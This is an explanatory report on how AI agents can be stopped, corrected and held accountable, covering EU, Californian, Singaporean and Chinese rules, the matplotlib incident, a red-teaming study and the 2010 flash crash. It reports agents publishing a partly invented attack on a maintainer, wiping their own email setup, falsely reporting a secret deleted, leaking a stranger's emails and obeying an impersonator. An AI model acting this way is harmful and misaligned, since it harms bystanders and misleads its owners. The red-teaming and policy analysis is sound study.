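The Act also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research and development, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the July attack, and might argue that this exclusion covers it. A regulator could answer that a company training commercial products isn't doing only research.

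### When the responsible party is missing

Article 20 does not require a provider to compensate anyone. In the EU, compensation falls largely under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems. The directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless.

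When a manufacturer is missing, the directive makes other businesses liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative as well as the manufacturer. If neither exists in the EU, liability passes to the fulfilment service, a company that stores, packs or ships the product. If the injured person can't identify any of these, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace can be liable on the same terms if its presentation would lead an ordinary consumer to think it was the seller.

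If nobody in the chain can pay, member states may use existing compensation schemes or set up new ones, preferably without public money. Because they don't have to, whether a victim gets anything could depend on the country.

This chain works best for physical goods. An agent downloaded directly from a foreign website may have no importer, warehouse or distributor. An authorised representative appointed under the AI Act could then be the only possible defendant in Europe, which is a reason to think carefully before accepting the role.

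Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers developed or supplied it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. The company's liability should cover many deployed agents. It is less clear whether giving away an open-weight model to attract customers to paid services is a commercial activity, and courts will have to decide.

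Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses. Hugging Face could not have relied on it against OpenAI, because companies can't claim.

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, removes one defence without creating a new duty. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still establish liability in the usual way. Defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it, or argue that somebody else was at fault.

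Matthias argued in 2004 that the maker of a learning machine cannot fairly be held responsible for what the machine does. California has in effect rejected the broadest form of that argument, but a defendant there can still show that a particular harm was unforeseeable.

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents, based on the principle that organisations remain answerable for what their agents do. It advises them to limit an agent's tools and permissions before launch, decide which actions need a person's approval, monitor the agent, and be able to take it offline. It also advises them to divide responsibilities clearly among their staff and with outside suppliers. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring this advice, but the framework deals more directly than AB 316 with whether the company will be able to stop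 its agent.

### One agent under three regimes

Suppose a private ambulance company in Rotterdam builds an agent that sorts emergency calls and dispatches crews. The agent uses a Californian developer's model through an API and gets its travel times from a traffic service in Canada. After an update, the traffic service lists a closed bridge as open. The agent sends a crew towards the bridge, the ambulance arrives late, and a patient with a heart attack suffers lasting damage.

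Under the AI Act, the ambulance company is both provider and deployer because it built the system and uses it. Dispatching ambulances is a high-risk use, but if the agent is in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The company would then need a working way to stop the agent, and would have to correct or disable it once the company had reason to think the agent broke the Act's requirements. The company could do this quickly by disconnecting the traffic service or, if it still employs human dispatchers, going back to them. Article 20 doesn't require any of this in December 2026, though the company has good reasons to do it anyway.

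The Californian developer already has duties, because the rules for general-purpose models cover any company that places one on the EU market, wherever it is based, according to the European Commission's guidance. If the ambulance company thinks the developer has broken those rules, it can complain through the route described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). But in this case the model worked properly, so a complaint about it would waste time and leave the bridge on the map.

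The traffic service is the party that can repair the fault, but under the Act it is neither a provider nor a deployer. The ambulance company can influence it mainly through a contract. If the high-risk rules come to apply to the agent, the two will have to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the ambulance company needs to comply. This requirement would not apply if the traffic service were free and open-source.

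The patient's position is simpler. Under the Product Liability Directive, a company that develops a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so the patient can sue the ambulance company. The patient can also sue the traffic service as the maker of a defective component. The directive gives traffic data for a navigation system as an example of a digital service that counts as a component. Each is liable for the whole amount, so the patient doesn't need to work out how to divide it. If the Canadian company can't be found, the ambulance company pays. The model's developer is liable only if the model itself was defective.

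If this happened in Sacramento, AB 316 would prevent the ambulance company and the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy. Both could still blame the traffic service and ask the jury to apportion fault. The patient would probably have to show that the ambulance company was negligent, perhaps because it never checked the travel times against its crews' reports. AB 316 wouldn't require anyone to switch the agent off.

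In Singapore, a company that followed the framework would have settled most of this before launch. It would have agreed with the traffic service on who reports errors and how fast, and decided when a dispatcher must approve the agent's choice. Requiring approval for every call would delay ambulances, so the company might require it only when the agent's route differed sharply from the usual one. That check could have caught the error before the patient was hurt, whereas the lawsuits in Rotterdam and Sacramento would begin afterward.

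In each place, the law puts most of the burden on the ambulance company. That makes sense for stopping the agent, which the company can do fastest, but less sense for repairing the traffic data, which the company can neither inspect nor change.

### Parties and interactions the Act leaves out

Gardhouse and colleagues regard outside toolmakers as perhaps the hardest case of the problem of many hands. An agent's tools largely determine what it can do and what harm it can cause, but their makers have no role of their own under the Act. The law relies on contracts, and it is unclear whether these will produce the cooperation needed to correct an agent.

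The Omnibus responds to part of this criticism by adding fines for failing to make the written agreement. But the fines apply to "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator covers providers, deployers, importers and similar roles, not a company that only supplies a tool. If that reading is right, once the rules applied to the ambulance company's agent, an authority could fine the company because the traffic service refused to sign.

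Interactions between agents are harder still, because when agents from several companies affect one another, no single company has all the information needed to understand what went wrong. The Act requires providers to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link to their system or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after they learn of the incident. But even a likely link can be hard to recognise when a combination of models, tools and settings caused the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office could start by pooling the information authorities already collect under the Act.

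They also doubt that a stop button will work well for agents. Someone must specify in advance what triggers an automatic shutdown, and an agent in a new situation may do harm that nobody listed. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent a payment or dispatched an ambulance. These are good reasons not to rely on the button alone, but weaker reasons to doubt its value, since in July OpenAI would have done much better to stop its agents late in a task than to leave them running.

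One reply to the criticism about missing roles is that the law doesn't have to cover everyone, provided it makes some known party pay. An ambulance company that expects to compensate patients has a reason to keep its dispatchers in practice, to demand error reports from the traffic service and to choose another supplier if it can't get them. Gardhouse and colleagues take a similar approach in recommending more use of contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

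This argument is persuasive when the known party has some bargaining power. A regional ambulance company can probably negotiate with a traffic service, but it will have to accept a large AI developer's standard terms. The argument is less persuasive for interactions between agents, since a court may find that every agent worked as designed and no product was defective.

Liability can also give a company a reason to give up control of its product. Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that can still update its software is liable if it fails to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer that has given up the power to update generally isn't, although it remains liable for defects that were present when it released the product. Most companies need to update their products to keep their customers, so this incentive will matter mainly to developers that want to avoid responsibility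 for a system after releasing it.

### When the person cannot reach the system

An order to correct a system has to be directed at a person. If a Dutch court told the ambulance company to shut down its agent, staff could do it that afternoon. If the company had published the agent's code and hundreds of strangers were running it with an open-weight model, the same order would shut down only the company's copy. The court would need a separate order for each of the other users or their hosting companies, if it could find them, and some would be outside its jurisdiction.

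The European Union acknowledged this when it banned systems for making sexual images without consent. In explaining the ban, it said it expects more from providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance by running it through their own website. When users get around the safeguards, a provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system, including whether the release was open-source. It is fair not to require the impossible of providers, but this doesn't help the people in the images.

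A charge of 5% of daily turnover gives a company a strong reason to use any means it still has of correcting a system. If it has none, the system will keep running even if the company pays the charge every day or its directors go to prison, and heavier penalties would not change this.

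## An agent whose operator was unknown: the matplotlib incident

In February 2026 an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers who maintain it, rejected the code. The agent then looked into his background and published a 1,100-word attack on his character. Shambaugh found the attack quickly and could see that the agent had made parts of it up. But he didn't know whose agent it was, so he couldn't ask anyone to stop it.

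### The attack

People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Its maintainers had received so many poor AI-written contributions that they required a person who understands the new code to take part in submitting it. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, broke this rule on GitHub, where programmers share and review code. It had also picked a task labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026), which the maintainers had set aside for beginners to learn on.

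*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) describes what followed, and three more posts under the same title continue the story. The agent combed through Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, searched the internet for personal information about him, and accused him of rejecting the code out of insecurity and prejudice against AI. It published the attack on its own blog and posted a link in the discussion of the rejected code. The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*, and the attack stayed online.

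About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented. Ars Technica retracted the article, and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh sees this as a sign that the system worked, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. No known person or publication was accountable for MJ Rathbun's post, so Shambaugh had to repair the damage himself and spent hours that day writing his own account.

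### What the operator said

The agent ran on OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own machines. OpenClaw uses the model the user chooses and wakes the agent at set times so it can work without being prompted. A text file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character. OpenClaw gives this file to the model on every turn, and the agent can rewrite it.

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and it used models from several providers, so no single company saw everything it did. The operator had told it to find bugs, submit fixes, blog about its work and set its own reminders for almost everything. When the agent reported a comment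 on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me".

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote it without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an agent. The agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period, which supports the first explanation, but nobody can verify an anonymous account or the files that came with it.

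Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, ran six OpenClaw agents at around the same time and found that they very rarely used OpenClaw's scheduling tools to act on their own unless explicitly instructed to. This independent evidence fits the operator's story reasonably well, since this operator had given such instructions.

The SOUL.md file may explain the tone of the attack. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, not to back down and to champion free speech. It contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the usual tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared, and the agent may have written them itself. Tracing the fault would therefore require the file's earlier versions, which Shambaugh had asked for before the operator came forward.

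The operator knew something had gone wrong, because the agent had reported the angry reaction to its post. The operator told the agent "you should act more professional" and left it running.

### Who could have stopped it

Several parties could have intervened. GitHub could have done so in two ways, because it hosted both the agent's blog and its code.

| Party | What it could have done | What it did |
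|---|---|---|
| Operator | Turn off the machine, rewrite SOUL.md, or require approval before the agent published anything | Told the agent to be more professional and left it running for six days |
| GitHub, as host of the code | Suspend the agent's account | No action that Shambaugh reports; he asked it to keep the account as a public record |
| GitHub, as host of the blog | Take down the attack | Left it up, even after the apology |
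| Model providers | Cut off the operator's access to their models | No action that Shambaugh reports |
| Authors of OpenClaw | Change the default SOUL.md, or add an approval step to later versions | No action that Shambaugh reports |
| Maintainers of matplotlib | Reject the code and answer the attack | Both |

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account soon became inactive. He doesn't say who shut it down. It was most likely the operator, since one of the agent's last posts was titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out".

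In his first post, Shambaugh argued that no central actor could shut such agents down, because they run on a mix of commercial and open-weight models, using free software that is already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. He is right about OpenClaw agents as a group. OpenClaw's developers can publish a safer version, but they can't make anyone install it or leave its limits in place.

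The argument is weaker for any one agent. MJ Rathbun needed GitHub to submit code, to comment and to publish its blog, so GitHub could have stopped nearly everything the agent was known to be doing without finding out who ran it. The agent might have moved to another site, the kind of substitution Hu and Rong expect, but in early 2026 it would probably have needed its operator's help. Shapira and colleagues report that their agents often got stuck during setup and that opening email accounts for them took a lot of human work. Newer models are presumably better at these tasks.

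The model providers were in a worse position than GitHub. Each saw only part of the agent's work and would have had to work out which customer was behind the GitHub account before it could act on a complaint. Even then, the operator could have switched to another provider or an open-weight model.

Two commenters on Shambaugh's blog wrote that strangers had tried to stop the agent by filling its GitHub pages with a test phrase that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue. At best, this would have interrupted the agent while it was using one of those models. The phrase may also have hindered Shambaugh. Chatbots kept breaking off when he asked them to research the incident, and the commenters blamed the phrase.

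GitHub had the means to stop the agent, though not to correct it. It also had a reason not to delete the account, since the victim wanted it preserved. Suspending the account would have stopped the agent and kept the account intact.

### When the owner or the platform is known

Knowing who runs an agent doesn't guarantee that the person can stop it in time. When an agent began deleting the email of a safety director at Meta, it was clear who was responsible, and she noticed the fault as it happened. But she was away from the computer it was running on and had no working way to stop it remotely, so she had to run to the machine. An operator who checks on an agent once a week, as some OpenClaw users do, would have lost the whole inbox.

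The company that ran Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, was well placed to correct the agents because it held every account and could suspend any of them. According to Mutlac's *The Lobster's Shell*, an unsigned blog post, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents within days, and about 17,000 people had registered them, an average of roughly 88 each. If the company had wanted to deal with the owners, it would have had a fairly manageable number of people to contact.

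But the platform was not very capable of correcting agents. Its founder had built it by telling an AI agent what to make, a practice known as vibe coding, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that the security firm Wiz found a misconfigured database that exposed 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. An access token works like a password, so anyone who copied one could post as the agent it belonged to. Until Moltbook replaced the tokens, it could not be sure that an agent's registered owner was responsible for the agent's posts.

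Suspension did work once, by accident. A researcher in the study by Shapira and colleagues tricked an agent into spreading a false accusation against an invented person. The agent couldn't post the accusation on Moltbook, which had temporarily suspended its account for an unrelated reason, but the suspension didn't affect email, and the agent sent the accusation to all its contacts.

### Whom an agent obeys

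An owner who corrects an agent by instructing it relies on the agent to recognise its owner. Shapira and colleagues tested whether agents do. They gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted command-line access on isolated machines, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The study documents eleven cases, most of them failures, and five more in which the agents behaved better than the researchers had expected. It wasn't meant to measure how often agents fail, and both models are now well behind the best ones.

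In one case, a researcher who didn't own the agent gave it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting a message, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account and asked her to confirm. It then wiped its email setup without consulting its owner, who had to reinstall everything by hand.

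The agent had removed only the email software on its own machine, though the paper calls this deleting the owner's mail server. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the message containing it was still in the mailbox at the email provider. Anyone who asks an agent to repair its own mistake should therefore check the result independently.

The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One agent gave a stranger the senders and subjects of 124 emails and then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a social security number but handed over the entire email that contained it.

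A researcher also managed to impersonate the agent's owner. The researcher first changed their display name to match the owner's, but the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. The agent followed an order to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the researcher administrative access.

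A stranger could therefore use the owner's off switch, and a stricter agent might keep the owner from using it. Another researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that a thief had taken over his usual accounts. Both agents refused him and rejected every other proof of identity he offered. They were right to doubt him, but they would also have locked out a real owner whose accounts had been stolen.

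Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy whoever is speaking most urgently, most recently or most coercively. This is partly because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, so a line stating who the owner is has no more authority than a line from someone claiming to be the owner. Better models may be harder to fool, but Shapira and colleagues doubt that better engineering around the model will be enough.

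The owner's instructions did work when he gave them. One agent had spent more than an hour promising an upset researcher that it would leave a chat server, but it dropped that plan immediately when its owner told it to stay. An owner who needs to be certain of stopping an agent should still use a method that doesn't depend on persuading it, such as cutting power to the machine or revoking its passwords.

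### Binding an agent to its operator

Shambaugh called for rules that would make AI agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. For some years, researchers had been proposing ways to identify agents. According to *Agents of Chaos*, in 2023 Shavit and colleagues listed identifiers traceable to a human among seven practices for deploying agents safely. In 2025 Chan and colleagues made identity part of a wider "agent infrastructure" of shared protocols, like those that secure connections to websites. The protocols would tie actions to agents or people, govern how agents deal with others, and help people report incidents and undo the damage.

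The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took up the subject in February 2026, the month of the attack, with an AI Agent Standards Initiative that prioritised identity, authorisation and security. NIST writes standards but doesn't enforce them, so a platform or a legislature would still have to require their use.

Anyone can copy a name, so a useful identifier needs something more. One common design uses a pair of matching digital keys, a private one that the agent keeps secret and a public one that it shares. An issuer, such as a company or a government registry, checks who the operator is and signs a credential that ties the public key to the operator's record. When the agent contacts a website, it signs its request with the private key. The website checks that signature and confirms that an issuer it trusts signed the credential and hasn't cancelled it.

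If the agent then causes harm, investigators can use the website's log to identify the issuer and the issuer's records to identify the operator. The issuer can also mark the credential as cancelled, and websites that check it will refuse the agent's next request. Both depend on keeping the private key secret. A leak like Moltbook's would let strangers sign requests as somebody else's agent, and investigators would trace the harm to the wrong person.

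### China's divided register

Most identity schemes reveal the operator to at least some of the businesses an agent deals with. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese national system that reveals the operator to none of them. Its authors helped to build the system or work for institutions involved in it, but they are unusually frank about its weaknesses. They give no figures on its use because they wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026.

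An operator first proves who they are to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a facial check. The ministry doesn't pass the name on. It sends the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number that stands for that person and that the ministry uses with no other organisation. The operator then registers each agent's public key with the center, which issues a credential saying only that a verified person or organisation stands behind the agent. (Companies prove their identity through the business register instead.)

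| Body | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The operator's name and reference number | Which agents the operator runs |
| State Information Center | The reference number and the agents registered under it | The operator's name |
| A website the agent uses | The agent's identifier and what it did there | The reference number and the name |

To trace an agent, a legal authority must order the center to hand over the reference number, then order the ministry to match it to a name. Only that authority sees both records. A thief or corrupt official with access to only one database couldn't connect an agent to a name.

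Both bodies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops it from ordering both to comply. Neither body notifies the operator of a trace, and no overseer can currently combine the two bodies' logs to review traces from start to finish. He and colleagues concede that a cryptographic scheme requiring several parties to cooperate to recover a name would resist abuse better. They defend their own scheme only for countries where courts credibly restrain the authorities, and they decline to say whether China is one.

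The system also lets government agencies ask the center to block an operator's credentials without learning the operator's name. Websites that check credentials will then refuse that operator's agents. The rules don't yet specify which agencies may ask, whether a block cancels existing credentials or only prevents new ones, or how an operator can appeal. These gaps matter to an operator with one bad agent and a hundred well-behaved ones, because a block could affect them all.

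### What an identifier would have changed

If GitHub had required a Chinese-style credential in February, the attack would have appeared anyway. The agent would have presented a valid credential, since its operator was a real person with no obvious reason to fear registration. Shambaugh would still not have learned the operator's name, because the credential is designed to prevent victims from tracing agents themselves. He would have had to persuade an authority to trace the agent, and the authority might not have bothered over an insulting blog post.

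Being able to trace the agent to its operator would still have helped. For six days the operator knew about the complaints and could have stopped the agent, but had little reason to hurry because nobody could send a legal demand or name the operator publicly. An operator who expected to be found might have done more than tell the agent "you should act more professional." Even after the operator came forward, Shambaugh could only make requests, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still lists the person who deployed the agent as unknown.

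Tracing an agent may lead to someone who isn't responsible for it. He et al. expect a black market in which people sell their verified identities, as has happened with other real-name systems. Because the facial check happens only once, one recruit could register any number of agents for somebody else. An operator may also know nothing about the agent. Krebs on Security describes an attacker who put a malicious package in an official update of Cline, an AI coding assistant, which gave a separate agent access that the developers using Cline had never agreed to.

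Revoking the credential would have shut the agent out of GitHub, but GitHub could already do that by suspending the account. Revocation helps most when an operator replaces each suspended agent with a new one, because a registry can block them all at once. Neither measure turns the agent off, though an identifier makes it easier to find someone who can. The attack also stays online until GitHub removes it.

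It also works only where someone demands it. Registration in the Chinese system is voluntary, and websites may accept agents without credentials. An operator who wants to stay hidden can use sites that don't check, unless identity checks by cloud and payment firms catch them first. Sites that compete for users may hesitate to turn away agents without credentials. GitHub could probably refuse them without losing many users, because programmers' agents have few better alternatives, but a small blog host might not be able to.

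GitHub could get much of the benefit with a simpler rule. It could require every agent's account to name a contact who can switch the agent off, and suspend the account if the contact doesn't reply to a serious complaint within a day. The contact could stay anonymous to everyone except GitHub. OpenAI adopted a similar default for its alerts after July. Under this rule, MJ Rathbun's operator would have had one day to respond instead of six. If the operator hadn't replied, the suspension would have stopped the agent's activity on GitHub.

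## Many owners and a failure that belongs to none: the 2010 flash crash and interacting AI agents

GitHub could have stopped MJ Rathbun because the trouble came from one agent with one account. Other failures come from many programs reacting to one another. Each program does roughly what its owner told it to, and each owner can switch its program off, but no owner can see or correct the whole system. The best-documented example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. An exchange stopped the slide in the market where it began, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades after the close, before anyone knew what had caused the crash.

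### How the selling fed on itself

Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The sequence of events below comes mainly from their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Worries about Greek debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

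The first buyers probably included many high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade in fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling what they had bought, often to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. Suppose traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute. A program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume then sells 1,800 in the next. It sells 5,400 if the traders pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000, even though no new buyer has arrived.

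| Time on 6 May 2010 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings; the E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up with only about 200 more than before; the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
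| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to rise |
| 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reaches its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |
| After the close | The exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |

Even professional traders could not easily see the danger. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), one of the investigators, describes what they found in the exchange's records. The number of buy orders close to the current price, which traders could watch, stayed steady for most of the afternoon. But across the full list of orders, the number of contracts buyers stood ready to take fell from about 100,000 that morning to 15,000 by 2:40 p.m. and about 1,000 five minutes later.

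### A pause that did not need a culprit

E-Minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), so the exchange could pause the whole market in them. Duffy (2010), then the exchange's executive chairman, told the Senate that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the exchange paused trading. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

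A five-second pause is long enough to matter when computers do most of the trading. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the exchange's current version of the pause, in which the exchange stops matching orders but traders can still enter, change and cancel them. This gives buyers time to arrive and sellers time to reconsider before another trade sets a new price.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the rest as prices recovered. So the exchange stopped the crash without finding or shutting down the program that had triggered it. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway. But the CFTC and SEC concluded that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the five-second pause.

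### When each firm used its own off switch

The fall spread to ordinary shares because some firms bought the cheap E-Minis and sold the shares in the index. As share prices dropped, many trading firms' systems paused automatically. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real or caused by a data error, and whether it was safe to resume trading. Some firms cut back their trading, and a significant number withdrew completely.

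These precautions were reasonable for each firm, but the firms that withdrew were the ones that normally bought when others wanted to sell. Without them, some orders to sell at any price could be filled only by "stub quotes", placeholder offers to buy for as little as a penny that nobody expected to use. The SEC's chairman, Schapiro (2010), reports in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* that one stock opened above $40, sold for a penny and closed above $40.

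Shares of Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in America, were down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later. Berman found it hard to believe that the entire market could not come up with $25 million to buy the shares when they were down 23%. He compares the firms' separate pauses in trading to a stadium crowd, where everyone can see the field if they all sit or all stand, but not if half sit and half stand.

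All the off switches worked, but using them separately made the crash worse. A common pause avoids this by stopping buyers and sellers together, but it has to cover every place where they can trade. That afternoon, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on as normal, and some people blamed the slowdown for sending orders to exchanges with even fewer buyers. Most of the firms that had withdrawn told Berman's colleagues that the slowdown had not affected their ability to trade. CME Group (2010) still urged regulators to require similar pauses in all stock markets. It had an interest in praising its own technology, but the regulators reached much the same conclusion.

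### Repair came before blame

As the markets closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. That undid more than 20,000 trades in 326 shares and funds. Twelve days later, the regulators' preliminary report still offered no real explanation of the crash, and they did not publish their full report until 30 September.

Even then, they didn't name the fund company. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that other news reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it was one of many firms trading that day. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded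 guilty to the practice. The exchanges might have been delayed for years if they had waited to identify a culprit before acting.

They could act sooner because the trades had passed through markets that kept records and had rules for cancelling obvious errors. The E-Mini traded on a single exchange, so the CFTC assembled the data in a few weeks. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, each with its own formats, so the SEC needed a dedicated team for three months to combine the data. In May it proposed a single record of orders across all these markets, to make the next investigation faster.

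Cancelling trades was an incomplete and somewhat arbitrary repair. An investor who sold at 61% below the earlier price was compensated, but one who sold at 59% below was not. Cancellation also took profits from people who had bought when almost nobody else would. Some firms had stopped trading during the crash partly because they feared the exchanges would cancel one side of a deal and leave them with the other. Uncertainty about which trades would be cancelled had therefore made the damage worse, and in September 2010 the SEC approved clearer rules.

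### Circuit breakers after the crash

America already had market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all share trading after a very large fall, but the drop on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. If the price of a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. In September the SEC extended the rule to about 1,000 companies and some funds. The exchanges have since replaced it with price bands, which block trades too far from a recent average price and pause trading only if the price stays at the edge of the band.

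Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day and again at 13%, and stops for the rest of the day at 20%. The index was down 8.6% at its worst on 6 May, according to slides from the CFTC and SEC (2010), so the same fall would now trigger a halt. The halt would also cover futures on American share indexes (JD Supra). Exchanges can halt trading in this way without knowing whose program is at fault.

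### AI agents that meet across companies

Few AI agents trade on anything like an exchange. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) studies what can go wrong when agents from different organisations interact. The report was written at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for Australia's industry department. It sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may control all the agents, as OpenAI did in July. Several organisations may send agents into a marketplace or platform with agreed rules. Or the agents may meet on the open internet, where there is no central authority.

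They give three reasons why habits from managing people won't be enough. Agents work so fast that a fault can spread before a person can intervene. A company can run thousands of copies of one agent, all with the same flaw, whereas its employees make different mistakes. And a copy may exist too briefly for the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit to deter it. The programs in the 2010 crash were similarly fast, but the firms behind them had lasting accounts at the exchanges, and investigators could still interview those firms months later.

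Buying agents from several suppliers only partly reduces the risk of identical flaws. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Reid and colleagues also describe the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from different developers worked together in mid-2025. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, until a person ended the search. Those models are now old, but the person could end the search only because one organisation ran the whole experiment.

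A similar problem could arise between companies during a shortage. Suppose forty hospitals use agents to buy medicines, and a rumour spreads that an antibiotic is running out. Pharmacy managers raise their stock targets, and their agents order more. The suppliers' pricing agents raise prices in response. The managers take the higher prices as a sign that the rumour is true, and raise their targets again. Any hospital can switch off its own agent, but then the others will buy the remaining antibiotic.

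If all the orders go through one marketplace, its operator can see the total, pause ordering for an hour and cancel the most extreme orders. If the agents buy by email from dozens of suppliers, nobody can do any of that. The table sorts controls from Reid and colleagues by whether one organisation can use them alone.

| Problem | What one organisation can do | What takes a shared venue or agreement |
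|---|---|---|
| Speed | Limit how many agents it runs and how often they act; let staff pause them | Monitor and restrict all participants' agents together |
| Identical flaws | Use different models; test its agents as a group | Make participants disclose which models they use |
| Short-lived identities | Give each copy an identifier tied to a named owner; shut down an agent's helpers along with it | Run an identity system that all participants recognise |
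| Misunderstandings | Make its agents exchange structured forms instead of free text | Agree what terms such as "deadline" mean, and reject messages in the wrong format |
| Actions nobody can take back | Keep a period in which it can cancel its own agents' work | Agree in advance how to settle disputes and who pays |

The last row may matter most, because once an agent has made a binding deal with another company, its owner can't reverse the deal alone. The owner has to ask the other company or go to court, while the agents keep operating at their usual speed. After the flash crash, the exchanges could cancel 20,000 trades within hours because their rules already allowed it.

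For now, this risk lies mostly in the future. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately. Agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks, and the other party in a negotiation was usually still a person. But a company can end up in a system of interacting agents without choosing to, for example when a customer sends an agent to talk to its customer-service agent. Companies that want a common pause would do well to agree on one before they need it, just as the exchange had its pause in place before the 2010 crash.

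### A theorem about dividing responsibility

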